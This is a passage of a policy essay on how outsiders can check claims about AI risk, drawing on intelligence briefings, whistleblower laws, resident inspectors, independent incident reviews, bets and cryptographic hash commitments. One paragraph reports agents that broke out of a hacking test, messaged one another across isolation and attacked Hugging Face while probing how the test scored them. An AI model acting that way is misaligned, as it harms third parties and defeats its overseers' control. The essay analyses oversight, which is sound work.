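The most direct check is to show the evidence to some of the people who will decide. In October 2002 the American intelligence agencies gave Congress a secret estimate of more than 90 pages on Iraq's weapons. It noted that the State Department's intelligence bureau doubted that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program. The published version dropped many of the qualifications. The *Washington Post* later reported that no more than six senators had read beyond the five-page summary. Bob Graham, the chairman of the Senate's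 intelligence committee, read the estimate and voted against the war. After the invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles of the weapons the estimate described.

Even a conscientious legislator may be unable to evaluate a secret briefing without expert help. In July 2003, Senator Jay Rockefeller attended one on a program to monitor Americans' communications without warrants. He wrote to Vice President Cheney that he could not evaluate the program because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff. Legislators who receive briefings on AI will need their own cleared technical staff, and should ask to hear from people inside the AI company who disagree with the briefing.

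The people in charge decide whether to give briefings, but a whistleblower channel lets an employee take her evidence to the authorities even if her managers would rather she didn't. The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter argued that existing whistleblower protections are insufficient because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks from AI involve nothing illegal. Its signatories asked companies to set up an anonymous way to report such risks to the board, to regulators and to an independent organization with relevant expertise. They also asked companies not to punish people who went public after other channels had failed.

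Laws have since granted part of this. In November 2025, the European Commission opened an anonymous channel for reporting breaches of the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, forbids developers of the most advanced models from stopping or punishing certain employees who report a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe, even if no other law has been broken. These employees can report to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company, and large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel. The protection covers only employees whose job involves assessing or managing the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who happens to discover something alarming may not be protected. An attorney general's office also has much more expertise in fraud than in neural networks, which is why the signatories had wanted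 an expert body among the recipients.

A channel works better if people can send documents through it. In 2021 Frances Haugen gave American regulators and Congress tens of thousands of pages of Facebook's internal documents, including research on how Instagram affected teenage girls. Legislators could read what the company's own staff had written, so her track record and motives mattered much less. They still mattered a little, because nobody who had only her selection could rule out Facebook's claim that it was misleading.

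Having outside evaluators permanently inside AI companies would reduce the problem of selection. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that AI companies let third-party evaluators work inside them, and committed Anthropic to doing so whatever its rivals did. The news agency ANI reported that month that Sam Altman had pledged OpenAI would match the commitment. The pledges are less than four weeks old, so outsiders can't yet judge them by results. How much the evaluators help will depend largely on whether they can publish without the company's permission, whether the company can dismiss them, and how much they can see. Shlegeris guesses that an ordinary technical employee's knowledge covers more than half of the gap between what a well-connected outsider knows and what the chief executive knows, so evaluators with an employee's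 access might still miss a good deal.

Other dangerous industries have tried this for decades. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission keeps resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant. Inspectors were stationed at Davis-Besse in Ohio in March 2002, when workers discovered that leaking acid had eaten a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid, leaving only a thin inner lining to hold the pressure. Being on site doesn't help if nobody looks in the right place. The commission also limits how long inspectors may stay at one plant, so that they don't grow too close to the people they inspect. AI companies could rotate evaluators too, although each newcomer would need months to learn how the company works. Insiders may now be only a few months ahead of well-connected outsiders, so evaluators will be most valuable for information that companies would never publish.

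Outsiders can also examine a company's records after something goes wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, broke out of a test of their hacking abilities and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Redwood Research and METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, published reports on the incident on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test scored them, not to steal the answers. If that conclusion had come only from OpenAI, people might not have believed it, because stealing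 the answers is the more obvious motive.

Policymakers learned more from this review than they would have from any number of worried employees, because it gave them numbers and a diagnosis from people with no stake in the company's reputation. But Hugging Face had announced the attack four days before OpenAI traced it to its own agents, so the public already knew about it. When an internal failure has no outside victim, nobody may know to ask for a review. Reviewers also can examine only the records that a company keeps and hands over. Two groups reading the same logs can catch each other's misreadings, but neither can notice what is missing from both copies.

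### Predictions, bets and sealed findings

Sometimes no intermediary is available, or the two sides can't agree on one. A speaker can then stake something on a prediction that follows from her evidence and that she is free to share. An employee who thinks a safety method is failing could predict that her company will replace it within six months. If she is right, outsiders gain some evidence that she knew something, as the Bloomingdale police did when Lance Gates boarded his flight.

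Someone who predicts catastrophe can back the prediction with a bet, but must be paid in advance because nobody would be around to collect afterwards. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan made such a bet with Yudkowsky. Caplan paid him $100 at once, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by the start of 2030. This amounts to a loan at about 5.5 per cent a year above inflation. If Yudkowsky could otherwise have borrowed at 2 per cent above inflation, the bet was good value for him only if he put the chance of doom by 2030 above about 35 per cent. But most people would not work out the interest on $100, and someone in urgent need of cash might accept similar terms on a much larger sum while expecting no catastrophe. A minister would learn something about a speaker's sincerity from a large bet of this kind, but nothing about her grounds for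 the prediction.

A speaker can also prove later that she knew something now. In 1610 Galileo saw through his telescope that Saturn seemed to have a companion on either side. To get credit for the discovery without revealing it, he sent other astronomers a jumble of letters that he could later rearrange into a Latin sentence announcing it. Kepler tried to unscramble the letters and got a different sentence, about two moons of Mars.

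A cryptographic hash does the same job more reliably. It is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a document of any length. With a good hash function, nobody can in practice work back from the string to the document or find a second document that gives the same string. A researcher who thinks her reasons are too dangerous to publish could write them down, publish the hash today, and release the document in five years, when the danger has passed. Readers could then recalculate the hash and confirm that she hadn't changed a word. (She should add some random characters to a short document, because otherwise someone could guess its contents and test each guess against the hash.)

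In 2007 the cryptographers Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger showed how a sealed prediction can mislead. They published a hash and announced that it committed them to a prediction of the winner of the next American presidential election. In fact they had made 12 documents, each naming a different winner, that all gave the same hash. They used an outdated function, MD5, to show that it was no longer safe. Newer functions prevent that trick, but they do not stop someone from publishing many hashes and opening only those that turn out well. Someone who seals ten independent predictions, each with a 30 per cent chance of coming true, has a 97 per cent chance of getting at least one right. A sealed finding is therefore worth much more if its author says in advance how many she has sealed and when she will open them all.

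Galileo's case shows a more basic limit. His anagram proved that he had seen something strange in 1610, but he had mistaken Saturn's rings for two companions, as Christiaan Huygens worked out almost 50 years later. A hash likewise proves what someone thought and when, but not that she was right. It also does little for a minister who has to decide this year, except show him that she is willing to be judged later. If her document can never safely become public, the hash doesn't show even that, and she would do better to give a sealed copy to an intermediary who can open it now.
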